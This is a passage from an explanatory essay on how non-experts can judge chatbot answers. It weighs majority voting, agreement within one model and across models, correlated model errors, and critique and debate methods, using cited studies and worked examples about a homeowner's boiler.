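People vary widely around these averages. Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer in 73% of cases and rejected it and solved the puzzle in 20%. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test or who enjoyed effortful thinking were more likely to correct the error. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt the wrong answer.

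Bean and colleagues also describe some participants in the medical study who steered conversations away from the model's mistakes. One participant appears to have deliberately held back some information and later used it to test the conditions the chatbot suggested. This check takes little effort, and the participant seems to have devised it without instruction. Others relied on weaker evidence, such as the impression that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

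This matters for inability arguments because people attempting a difficult and dangerous task may be more motivated than people filling in a survey for a few dollars. Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot that is right 60% of the time. If she accepts right and wrong answers at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 64% of the answers she accepts will be right. At the rates they found when participants received payment and feedback, 71% will be. The illustrative check from the previous section reached 80%, and the plumber reached 93%. Relying on the check instead of her own judgement would therefore add 16 percentage points in the first case and 9 in the second.

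Neither figure transfers directly to a specialised field. The puzzles needed no expertise, so novices could judge answers less accurately when questions require it. None of these experiments asked experts to judge the same answers, so they measure only the novice's side of the discernment gap. The three experiments that measured how well people tell finished chatbots' right answers from their wrong ones used models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures may not hold for newer models.

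## Does asking the same model many times show which answers are right?

A novice who can't judge an answer by reading it can ask the question again. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers on different occasions. If a model has learned the answer, it should mostly give the same one, whereas its guesses should vary. A homeowner whose boiler keeps losing pressure could use this as follows:

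1. Ask the same question in eleven separate conversations, so that earlier replies cannot influence later ones.
2. Reduce each reply to its final answer, such as "the pressure relief valve is leaking".
3. Count the replies that give each answer.

She can use the counts to choose the most frequent answer, however few votes it has, which always gives her something to act on. She can also use them to decide whether to trust that answer, for example by accepting it only if at least 80% of the replies agree. This second use is a filter, with its own precision and coverage, and it sometimes leaves her without an answer.

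Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency in 2022 as a way to raise accuracy. In an early test with 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The use of agreement as a measure of confidence came later. Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that Wang and colleagues did not propose it.

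### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that most of eleven samples are right is the chance of getting six or more right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11 ≈ 75%

Majority voting over many samples amplifies whichever answer is more likely, whether it is right or wrong. If each independent sample is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 samples is right about 98% of the time. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is right just 25% of the time, and adding more samples lowers that further.

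When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. In 100 samples, the right answer gets about 30 votes and each wrong one about 10, so the right answer wins more than 99% of the time, even though a single sample is usually wrong. If all the wrong samples gave the same answer, the right answer would lose about 70 to 30.

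A model's accuracy therefore doesn't show how well voting will work. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 stored answers to one question, 8 of them right. In a vote among nine answers drawn at random from the 20, the right answer wins 20.5% of the time if the wrong answers are all the same and 97.8% of the time if they are all different. Real wrong answers fall between these extremes. Across 104 combinations of recent reasoning models and tests, the paper found that ordinary voting scored a median of 5.8 percentage points higher than a stricter rule that required the right answer to get more than half the votes, because wrong answers often split the vote.

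Voting can also lower accuracy, even for a model that is right more often than not. Suppose again that the questions have two options, and that the model is right 90% of the time on half of them and 30% of the time on the other half. Single answers are right 60% of the time on average. With eleven votes per question, accuracy falls to 54%. With a very large number of votes, it falls to 50%, because the majority answer is right on every question in the first half and wrong on every question in the second. The samples here are independent, so the drop happens because the model's chance of being right varies between questions.

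In the same example, agreement would still be an excellent filter. About 90% of samples agree on each question in the first half, and about 70% agree on each question in the second. With enough samples, a user who requires 80% agreement keeps the first half and drops the second, which gives 100% precision and 50% coverage. But if the model were right only 10% of the time on the second half, about 90% of samples would agree on every question, and the filter could not separate the two halves. The filter's value depends on whether the model repeats its wrong answers less consistently than its right ones.

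### When voting makes answers worse

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times or slightly more. The vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

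Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting caused many modest losses and a few large gains. If 20% of the samples are right and 60% agree on one wrong answer, voting cuts the chance of a right answer from 20% to almost zero. If 40% are right and the rest are scattered among different wrong answers, voting raises that chance from 40% to nearly 100%. Someone with a long list of hard questions would gain slightly from voting with these models, while someone with one hard question would more often lose by it. Qwen's result is more informative because Llama's single answers were barely better than random guessing, which would score 25%.

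Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested even smaller models, with about a billion parameters or fewer, on two sets of maths problems. They compared a vote of five samples with the single answer each model gives with randomness turned off. Voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of the problems. It also corrected some errors, and overall accuracy rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and test and fell by three points in the other. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. A homeowner has little reason to act on an answer that wins so narrowly.

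These are all weak models that few people would rely on for an important question. Stronger models lose much less. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance test. Each model answered each question five times. For a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, voting corrected 98 wrong first answers but replaced 58 right ones with wrong ones. For GPT-5, it corrected 18 and replaced no right answers.

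When the majority answer is wrong, the right answer may not appear among the other samples either. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition maths questions, taking a majority vote over 16 samples each time. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect judge choosing among them could not have corrected the other 57%.

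Ma and Zhang then collected eight more responses and replaced the majority answer only when enough of the eight agreed on a different one. They counted rescues, where the change corrected an error, separately from regressions, where it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed the answer, and never did when they required seven of the eight to agree. They got better results by having the model write programs to calculate the answer, then running them. Per 100 cases, the programs produced 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions with a threshold of five out of eight, and 2.6 rescues and no regressions with a threshold of six. A novice can run a program without understanding the mathematics, but few questions about boilers or medicines have answers that a short program can compute.

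### How far agreement shows that an answer is right

Ding's audit is the most detailed test of the second use. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computer science course put questions to three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They collected 50 responses each time, 265,000 in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Several participants usually tested the same question, each with their own prompts, so Ding could see which errors recurred.

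For each combination of model, test and prompting method, Ding calculated the rank correlation between the share of samples that agreed and whether the majority answer was right. A value of 0 means no relation, and higher values mean answers with more agreement are more often right. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so agreement gives some indication of whether an answer is right but leaves much of the difference between right and wrong answers unexplained.

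The lowest value was for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, although GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three models on that test. In 77% of its GPQA results, at least 80% of its samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate on the same questions.

The table shows the effect of using 80% agreement as a filter on the GPQA answers. The first three columns of figures come from Ding, and the rest are calculated from them. For gap closure, the expert is the plumber from the earlier example.

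| Model | Majority answer right | Coverage | Precision | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 63% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 59% | 61% | 69% | 48% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | 73% | 39% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 83% | 71% | 10% |

For GPT-4.1, the filter raises precision by only four points. Its discernment is about 0.12, compared with about 0.2 for people who read explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. Those readers saw different questions and models, though. The filter works much better for GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, which a novice can easily request. Real experts would probably do worse than the plumber on questions this hard, so the gap closure figures may be too low.

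Many of the errors persisted when the model was asked again. On 28% of the GPQA questions that participants put to GPT-4.1, every participant who tried the question got a wrong majority answer with at least 80% agreement among the model's responses. Their prompts differed, so rewording a question will often fail to expose this kind of error.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and asked again. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%, though with so few questions these drops are uncertain. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in every order on only 35% of the questions. The order could also affect the homeowner's results if she asks "is it the valve or the expansion vessel?" eleven times. Swapping the two in half of the conversations, or asking an open question,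 would be safer.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to find out why samples agree on wrong answers. For each question, they used the other participants' runs to estimate how often the model gave each wrong answer. They then simulated samples by drawing answers independently with those probabilities. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers in GPQA and 59% to 78% in AIME. In a separate test of five open models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

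So most agreement on wrong answers can be explained without any special link between the samples. On some questions, a wrong answer is the model's most likely output, and taking more samples only confirms that it is the most likely, not that it is right. The analysis doesn't explain why that answer is the most likely. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85 for using agreement to tell right answers from wrong ones, depending on the model and test.

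Ding's figures may overstate the problem because a minority of the GPQA questions appear ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, so some correct answers may have been counted as errors. The participants did not record which version of each model they used, although a smaller repeat with known versions again found GPT-4.1 more consistent than mini but no more accurate. The main audit included no models trained to reason at length, which people now commonly use for hard questions. An exploratory run on three Claude models that reason internally found error rates of 20% to 43% among GPQA answers with at least 80% agreement, but it covered only 48 questions with ten samples each.

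Agreement is more useful for saving effort. Ding simulated a user who stops asking once the answers have settled. This user needed 20 samples on average instead of 50 and was wrong no more often.

### Models that reason before answering

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and compared each model's answers with and without a long chain of reasoning. Both models answered 1,171 questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, eight times in each mode.

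To measure how far wrong answers coincide, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the answer a, this is:

collision = Σ n_a × (n_a − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

If five samples are wrong and four of them give the same answer, the collision is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. With reasoning on, collision rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. For Qwen3-32B on GPQA, it rose from 0.61 to 0.74. The increase was about as large when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, which suggests that it didn't occur merely because reasoning left a harder set of problems unsolved.

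Reasoning also made errors less common. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On the main maths set, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned. Voting therefore corrects fewer answers for a reasoning model, and the errors that remain are harder to spot.

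Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones much better in Althoubi's tests than in Ding's audit. With reasoning on, its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94 on the main maths set and 0.81 to 0.83 on the other four sets. Without reasoning it was slightly higher. All are well above the roughly 0.6 that Steyvers and colleagues measured for human readers. The results may differ from Ding's because Althoubi's sets mixed easy and hard questions, and a model is usually both consistent and right on easy ones. An inability argument usually concerns hard questions, for which Ding's lower figures are probably the better guide.

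Multiple-choice questions also limit what agreement can show, because a lucky guess looks the same as an answer the model knew. Althoubi's lowest AUROC was 0.605 on GPQA, for Gemma-3-12B, a Google model without reasoning training. Althoubi estimates that about half of that model's right answers were lucky guesses, and that no signal drawn from its own output could have scored above 0.735.

Leading models make few errors on easier tests, but they tend to repeat the ones they make. In Ku's study, the six strongest models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the 1,037 law school questions, and taking the majority answer raised their scores by less than two points. When they were wrong, all five samples typically chose the same wrong answer. GPT-5's majority answer was right 99% of the time, so a user could trust almost any of its unanimous answers, but its single answers on this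 test were almost as reliable. The test measures reasoning and requires no legal training, so the result may not extend to questions about obscure facts.

Harder tests leave more errors for voting to correct, but extra votes soon add little. Gui and colleagues tested four setups of recent open reasoning models on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from many fields. Voting among nine answers gave the right one on 39% to 66% of the questions, depending on the setup. Increasing the number of answers to 17 added only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

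Bahuguna tried to repeat the GPQA experiment with three reasoning models but could not get comparable results on a small budget. One model was unavailable, and the other two often reached their output limit before answering. For stronger models, Bahuguna cites another team, also led by a Zhang, which asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions, each in several wordings. The models were right about 90% of the time. In 60% of their errors, they gave the same wrong answer to at least 80% of the wordings.

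A filter that required 80% agreement would therefore have accepted 60% of the errors. Even if it accepted every right answer, it would raise precision only from 90% to about 94%. An expert with the plumber's acceptance rates would raise it to 99%, so the filter would close at most a little over 40% of the gap. This test varied the wording instead of repeating the same question, which should make it a somewhat harder test of consistency.

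Giving more weight to samples in which the model is more confident does not seem to improve on a plain majority vote. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this across eight models and five test sets, and none of the 280 combinations beat the majority vote by a statistically significant margin. Bahuguna found a likely reason in Qwen2.5-7B, which has usually committed to an answer, right or wrong, by the time it writes it. Even samples that disagreed with the majority typically gave their chosen option odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next most likely one.

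### Answers in free text

Most questions a novice asks don't have multiple-choice or whole-number answers. Eleven replies about a boiler will differ in wording even if they all identify the same faulty part, so counting identical replies would show no agreement. Ding names two earlier methods that extend the idea to free text.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023 to find false statements in long replies, which often mix them with true ones. After getting a reply, the user asks the same question several more times and checks each sentence of the first reply against the others. If the first reply gives a boiler's normal pressure as 1.5 bar and the others give 0.8, 2.5 and 3, that sentence is suspect, even if everything else matches. A second program or a language model can do the comparing.

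Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in the same year. It measures how widely the answers vary in meaning. The method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then calculates the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, with p_i as the share of answers in group i:

semantic entropy = −Σ p_i × ln(p_i)

Suppose six of ten replies blame the relief valve, three the expansion vessel and one a leaking radiator. The entropy is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten blamed the valve, and 2.30 if each blamed a different part. A low value is a reason to trust the answer, just as a high share of votes is for multiple-choice questions.

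Grouping answers by meaning can take some knowledge. A patient may not know that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, and could think that two matching answers disagree. She could ask a model whether two answers mean the same thing, which is usually an easier question than whether either is right.

Both methods rely on disagreement, so neither can detect an error that the model makes every time. Tan and colleagues studied these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). According to Althoubi, they drew fifteen samples per question and called an error self-consistent if all the samples were wrong and had the same meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for these errors, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.88 for other errors.

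The low figure follows almost directly from the definition. If every sample means the same thing, the entropy is 0, so the error looks at least as trustworthy as any right answer. In practice, it matters how many of a model's errors are of this kind, and better models don't seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues found that these errors stayed as common or became more common as models grew larger. According to Bahuguna, Tan's team concluded that catching such errors takes a check from outside the model.

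## Does agreement between different models show that an answer is right?

If a model makes the same mistake every time, asking it again only makes the mistake look more reliable. A homeowner whose boiler is losing pressure could instead ask a model from another company. Companies train their models separately, so the second model may get right what the first gets wrong. If both models blame the relief valve, she has a second opinion, which she wouldn't get by asking the first model eleven times.

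Agreement between two models is good evidence that an answer is right only if the models make different mistakes. They may make the same ones, since their developers train them on much of the same public text.

### An example with two models

Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 four-option questions right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49 questions and both are wrong on 9. If each picks at random among the three wrong options, they pick the same one on 3 of those 9. They therefore agree on 52 questions and are right on 49 of them, or 94%.

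Now suppose the models tend to get the same questions wrong. Both are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 20, and they give the same wrong answer on 12 of those 20 (60%). They agree on 72 questions but are right on only 83% of them.

| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49 | 60 |
| Only one right | 42 | 20 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 8 |
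| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | 12 |
| Coverage (models agree) | 52% | 72% |
| Precision (agreed answers that are right) | 94% | 83% |
| Gap closure, compared with the plumber | 95% | 52% |

Each model is right 70% of the time in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the overlap. The homeowner can't tell which column applies to her by counting agreements, because the models agree more often in the column where agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

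The overlap matters even more over a long job. If she could get an answer the models agreed on at each of ten independent steps, she would get all ten right 55% of the time in the first column and 16% in the second. The rate would be 3% with no filter and 63% with the plumber.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 four-option exam questions, and of 349 models on 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options. For each pair of models, it counted only the questions both got wrong, because two accurate models will often agree just by being right. On the first set, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

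Models from the same company shared a larger proportion of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the first set, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the overlap, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than 5. Choosing a second model from another company therefore reduces the overlap only a little.

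Some wrong options look plausible to everyone, so models can be expected to share more errors than they would by picking at random. But the homeowner still gets the same wrong answer twice. A more serious doubt is that some of these "errors" may be right answers marked wrong because of a mistake in the answer key. That would inflate the overlap most among accurate models, which make few real errors.

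Ding ran a small check with newer models, comparing GPT-4.1's majority answers with those of three Claude models on 46 of the graduate-level GPQA questions. The estimate of chance agreement accounted for each model's tendency to choose certain answer letters more often.

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
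| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The result for Opus was not statistically significant, and all three results rest on very few questions. On the shared errors, both companies' models usually repeated their answer in most samples, so requiring each model to answer consistently first would have caught few of these errors. All four models missed six of the questions. On one of these, they all gave the same answer, which suggests the answer key may be wrong.

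GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on between 22 and 29 of the 46 questions. Ten of the answers it shared with Haiku were wrong, as were ten of those it shared with Sonnet, so at least a third of the agreed answers in each of these pairs were wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right on questions this hard than in the two-model example.

Agreement can also mislead on questions of judgement. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose what students had misunderstood in 100 maths tutoring conversations. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the diagnosis human raters settled on. They also agreed with one another more than the human raters had before discussing their differences. Someone who saw only the models'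 answers could easily have taken their agreement as proof of a reliable diagnosis.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A larger panel of models may not outvote an error that two models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 four-option questions to 15 models without internet access. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote often failed to select that model's answer. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help.

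Voting can still help a novice who doesn't know which model is best. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them. The 98.4% figure overstates the panel's ability, because with 15 models and four options, at least one model will often be right by luck.

The vote also treats a narrow win the same as a unanimous one. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so unanimous answers would be right at least 95% of the time, even if the models all chose the same wrong option on those 5. However, a user who accepted only unanimous answers would get an answer to at most a third of her questions, mostly the easy ones.

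A novice might do better by using agreement to find the best model and then relying on that one. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested this idea by running several models in different modes on eye charts and comparing each one's accuracy with how often it matched the pool's most common answer. The two rates were almost identical. For example, one version of GPT matched the pool on 97.2% of the symbols and was right on 97.0%, while one version of Gemini matched on 44.2% and was right on 43.0%.

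Agreement between models is a useful sign only where the most common answer is usually correct. One chart contained only symbols facing right, and the models tended to answer "right" anyway, so they agreed and were correct for the wrong reason. If the symbols had faced left, judging the models by agreement would have made the most biased one look best.

### How many independent opinions is a panel worth?

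Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated sources add. Suppose n models make errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. Averaging their answers reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent answers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten models count as ten independent models if their correlation ρ is 0, but as one if ρ is 1. As the number of models n grows, the equivalent number of independent models approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 a panel of any size counts as at most two.

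*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, by having them bet on answers to questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their combined answer was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

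Begin and colleagues also compared four small models from different families. The correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At those values, ten runs of one model count as 1.40 independent forecasters, and one run from each of two different models counts as 1.43. The homeowner would therefore gain about as much by asking a second model once as by asking the first one nine more times.

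Preference training, such as RLHF, seems to cause part of the correlation. It raised the correlation between runs from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version with 70 billion. These correlations are between runs of the same model, so they don't show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike.

The correlation was much higher in Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro writes that the three models count as approximately 1.3 independent forecasters, but the formula gives a lower figure:

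3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.18

The figure of 1.3 is 1/0.77, the limit as the number of models grows. Correcting it slightly strengthens Spiro's point, because the second and third models together add less than a fifth of an independent opinion.

Some of that correlation is unavoidable, though. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster has given it a low probability, so they all err in the same direction. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At those levels, three people would count as 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters.

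Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine larger models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation between errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent models, and adding more similar models could raise that number only to about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

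Agreement can still be a useful filter when the effective number of models is low. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Accepting only unanimous answers would therefore raise precision from 72% to 91% and close almost four-fifths of the gap to an expert with the plumber's acceptance rates, but it would cover only 32% of the items. Independent models of the same accuracy would have been right on practically all their unanimous answers. In the two-model example with overlapping errors, the correlation is 0.52 and the models count as only 1.3 independent models, but accepting the answers they agree on still closes half the gap.

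### Where a second model helps most

The best results come from mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) compared two ways of choosing among twelve answers that one model, Qwen3-235B, gave to each question. One was a majority vote of the twelve, and the other picked the answer most common among four models from different companies that had each answered the question once. The four-model method raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7% on 30 competition maths questions and from 65.4% to 72.6% on 674 olympiad questions. On GPQA the gain was only 2.6 points, too small to rule out chance.

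Liu also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer, which no check based on agreement can detect. This never happened on two sets of 30 competition problems. It happened on 4% of the olympiad questions, 3% of the GPQA questions and 14% of a broad set of exam questions with up to ten options. Liu attributes the 14% figure to the number of options, but more options should make models less likely to agree by chance.

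The set-up may also have lowered the models' accuracy. The four-model consensus was right on only 37% of GPQA questions, even though one of the four was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 63% by itself in Ding's smaller sample. The percentages may therefore not apply to the same models in normal use.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests disagreement between models as a warning that an answer is wrong. In the main method, a second model reads the first model's answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write the same words, and a low probability counts as a warning. On exam questions, this method had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

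Chatbots don't normally show these probabilities, but a novice can use a simpler version that Gorbett and Jana also tested, asking the second model the question from scratch and checking whether the two answers match. The table gives each method's AUROC for pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over five points.

| Method | Exam questions | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | School maths |
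|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the second model's own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Second model's probability for the first answer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy over ten samples from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Ask the second model whether the first answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Comparing answers did best on three of the four sets and nearly matched the best method on the fourth. On the exam questions, its AUROC corresponds to a discernment of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. Asking the second model whether the first answer was right barely beat guessing. The homeowner should therefore ask the second model her original question without showing it the first model's answer.

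These figures favour the method somewhat, because the second model was always more accurate. In one pair on the maths questions, the first model got 37% right and the second 90%. Someone with access to both would do better to use the second alone. On exam questions, however, the main method worked about as well when the two models were close in accuracy, provided they came from different families. On trivia it worked much worse. In a pair that differed in accuracy by only one percentage point, its AUROC fell to 0.42, worse than guessing, probably because the two models lacked the same facts.

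All of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Kim and colleagues found more overlap among more accurate models, so comparing two leading chatbots may give a weaker warning than comparing these pairs did.

Models can also compare answers piece by piece. In *EdgeJury* (Kumar, 2026), four small models answer a question, then review one another's answers without being told which model wrote each one. A model then uses the answers and reviews to write a final answer. On questions about common misconceptions, this method raised accuracy to 76.2%, from 62.8% for a single model. Without the reviews, accuracy was 7.6 points lower, so more than half the gain depended on them.

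The last step splits the final answer into claims and labels a claim "consistent" if at least three of the four original answers support it and none contradicts it. In a sample checked by hand, 94.2% of the claims with this label were right. A novice could do much the same with a long reply about her boiler by trusting only the parts that other models also gave. Kumar notes that the step can't detect a misconception that all four models share.

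### Does disagreement warn better than agreement reassures?

When two models give incompatible answers, at least one of them must be wrong, but agreement doesn't guarantee that either is right. In the two-model example, whether disagreement is a stronger signal than agreement depends on how much the models' errors overlap.

Before any check, the odds that the first model's answer is right are 2.3 to 1. If the models' errors are independent, agreement multiplies those odds by 7 and disagreement divides them by 3, so agreement is the stronger signal. If their errors overlap, agreement only doubles the odds and disagreement divides them by about 4, so disagreement is the stronger signal. Disagreement lowers the odds more in this case because models that fail on the same questions also succeed on the same questions, so they seldom disagree when the first model is right.

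The pattern changes with more models, because one differing answer breaks unanimity. In Kohli's panel of nine models, the majority answer was right on 72% of all items and on 63% of those where the models were not unanimous. Unanimity multiplied the odds that the majority answer was right by about 4, while a lack of unanimity divided them by only 1.5. A novice therefore learns more from disagreement when using two models, but more from the rarer cases of full agreement when using nine.

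### What a novice can do when models disagree

When the two models disagree, the homeowner can discard the question. In the example with overlapping errors, she would lose 28 questions in 100, and she would waste information, since one of the two answers is right on 20 of those 28. In Ding's check, too, one of the two models was right in roughly two-thirds or more of the disagreements. A disagreement therefore narrows an open question to two answers, one of which is probably right.

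When two models disagree and she knows which is better, she can follow that one. Suppose the better model is right on 90 questions, the other on 75, and both on 72. The better model is then right alone on 18 questions and the other on only 3. If she doesn't know which is better, she can ask a third model, but at the correlation Kohli measured, this raises the effective number only from 1.4 to 1.7. The third model may also be less accurate than usual on these questions, since the first two disagree mostly on hard ones.

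When two models disagree, a user can sometimes choose between their answers by comparing how much harm each would do if it were wrong. If one chatbot tells the patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe and another tells her to ask a doctor first, she should ask, even if she thinks the first answer is more likely to be right.

She can also use disagreement to decide which answers to check. Instead of looking up all 100 in a manual or another published source, she could look up only the 28 on which the models disagree. If she settled all of those correctly, she would have 88 right answers instead of 70. The other 12 are errors the models share, so she would have no reason to look them up.

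## Can a non-expert judge an answer from models' critiques of it?

When two chatbots disagree about her boiler, the homeowner can ask each one what is wrong with the other's answer. She may recognise a mistake when a model points it out, even if she could not find it herself. Voting and comparing models only show her how many answers match. A critique gives her reasons, though she then has to decide whether to believe them.

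### Four ways to get a critique

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two sentences in Lojban, an artificial language, better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differ in one word, *klaku* in the first and *krixa* in the second. GPT-4 chose the first, explaining that *klaku* means "to cry" and *krixa* means "to scream." Someone who knows no Lojban could test that answer in several ways.

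In self-critique, she asks GPT-4 to look for mistakes in its own answer. She can also get a critique from another model by pasting the answer into a different chatbot and asking whether it is right. The second chatbot might confirm the meaning of *klaku* or wrongly object to the grammar.

In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, and she can question the model, for example about other meanings of *krixa*. Researchers usually assign the model its answer, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it prefers, as an ordinary chatbot does.

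In debate, a different model argues for each sentence, and the two can reply to each other. The model defending *krixa* might claim that the word covers any display of grief, and its opponent might answer that it means crying out, not weeping.

Self-critique is the easiest of these, but there is little evidence that it works. A 2024 review by Kamoi and colleagues, cited in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), found no reliable demonstration that models can correct themselves on general tasks using only their own feedback. The review predates most models that reason at length before answering, which may do better.

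### What a critique has to do

A critique helps only if the critic finds real flaws, raises few false objections to sound answers, and reduces the dispute to something the judge can check. The Lojban question meets the last condition unusually well because its answer depends on two dictionary entries.

A critic can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), programmers reviewed GPT-4's explanations of why 648 short programs did or did not work. They found problems in 323 of the explanations that reached the right verdict. That rate is probably higher than normal, because the researchers deliberately included about 325 programs with bugs that GPT-4 had missed, then told it to point out the bug. Still, a novice who acts on a flawed explanation may try to fix the wrong thing.

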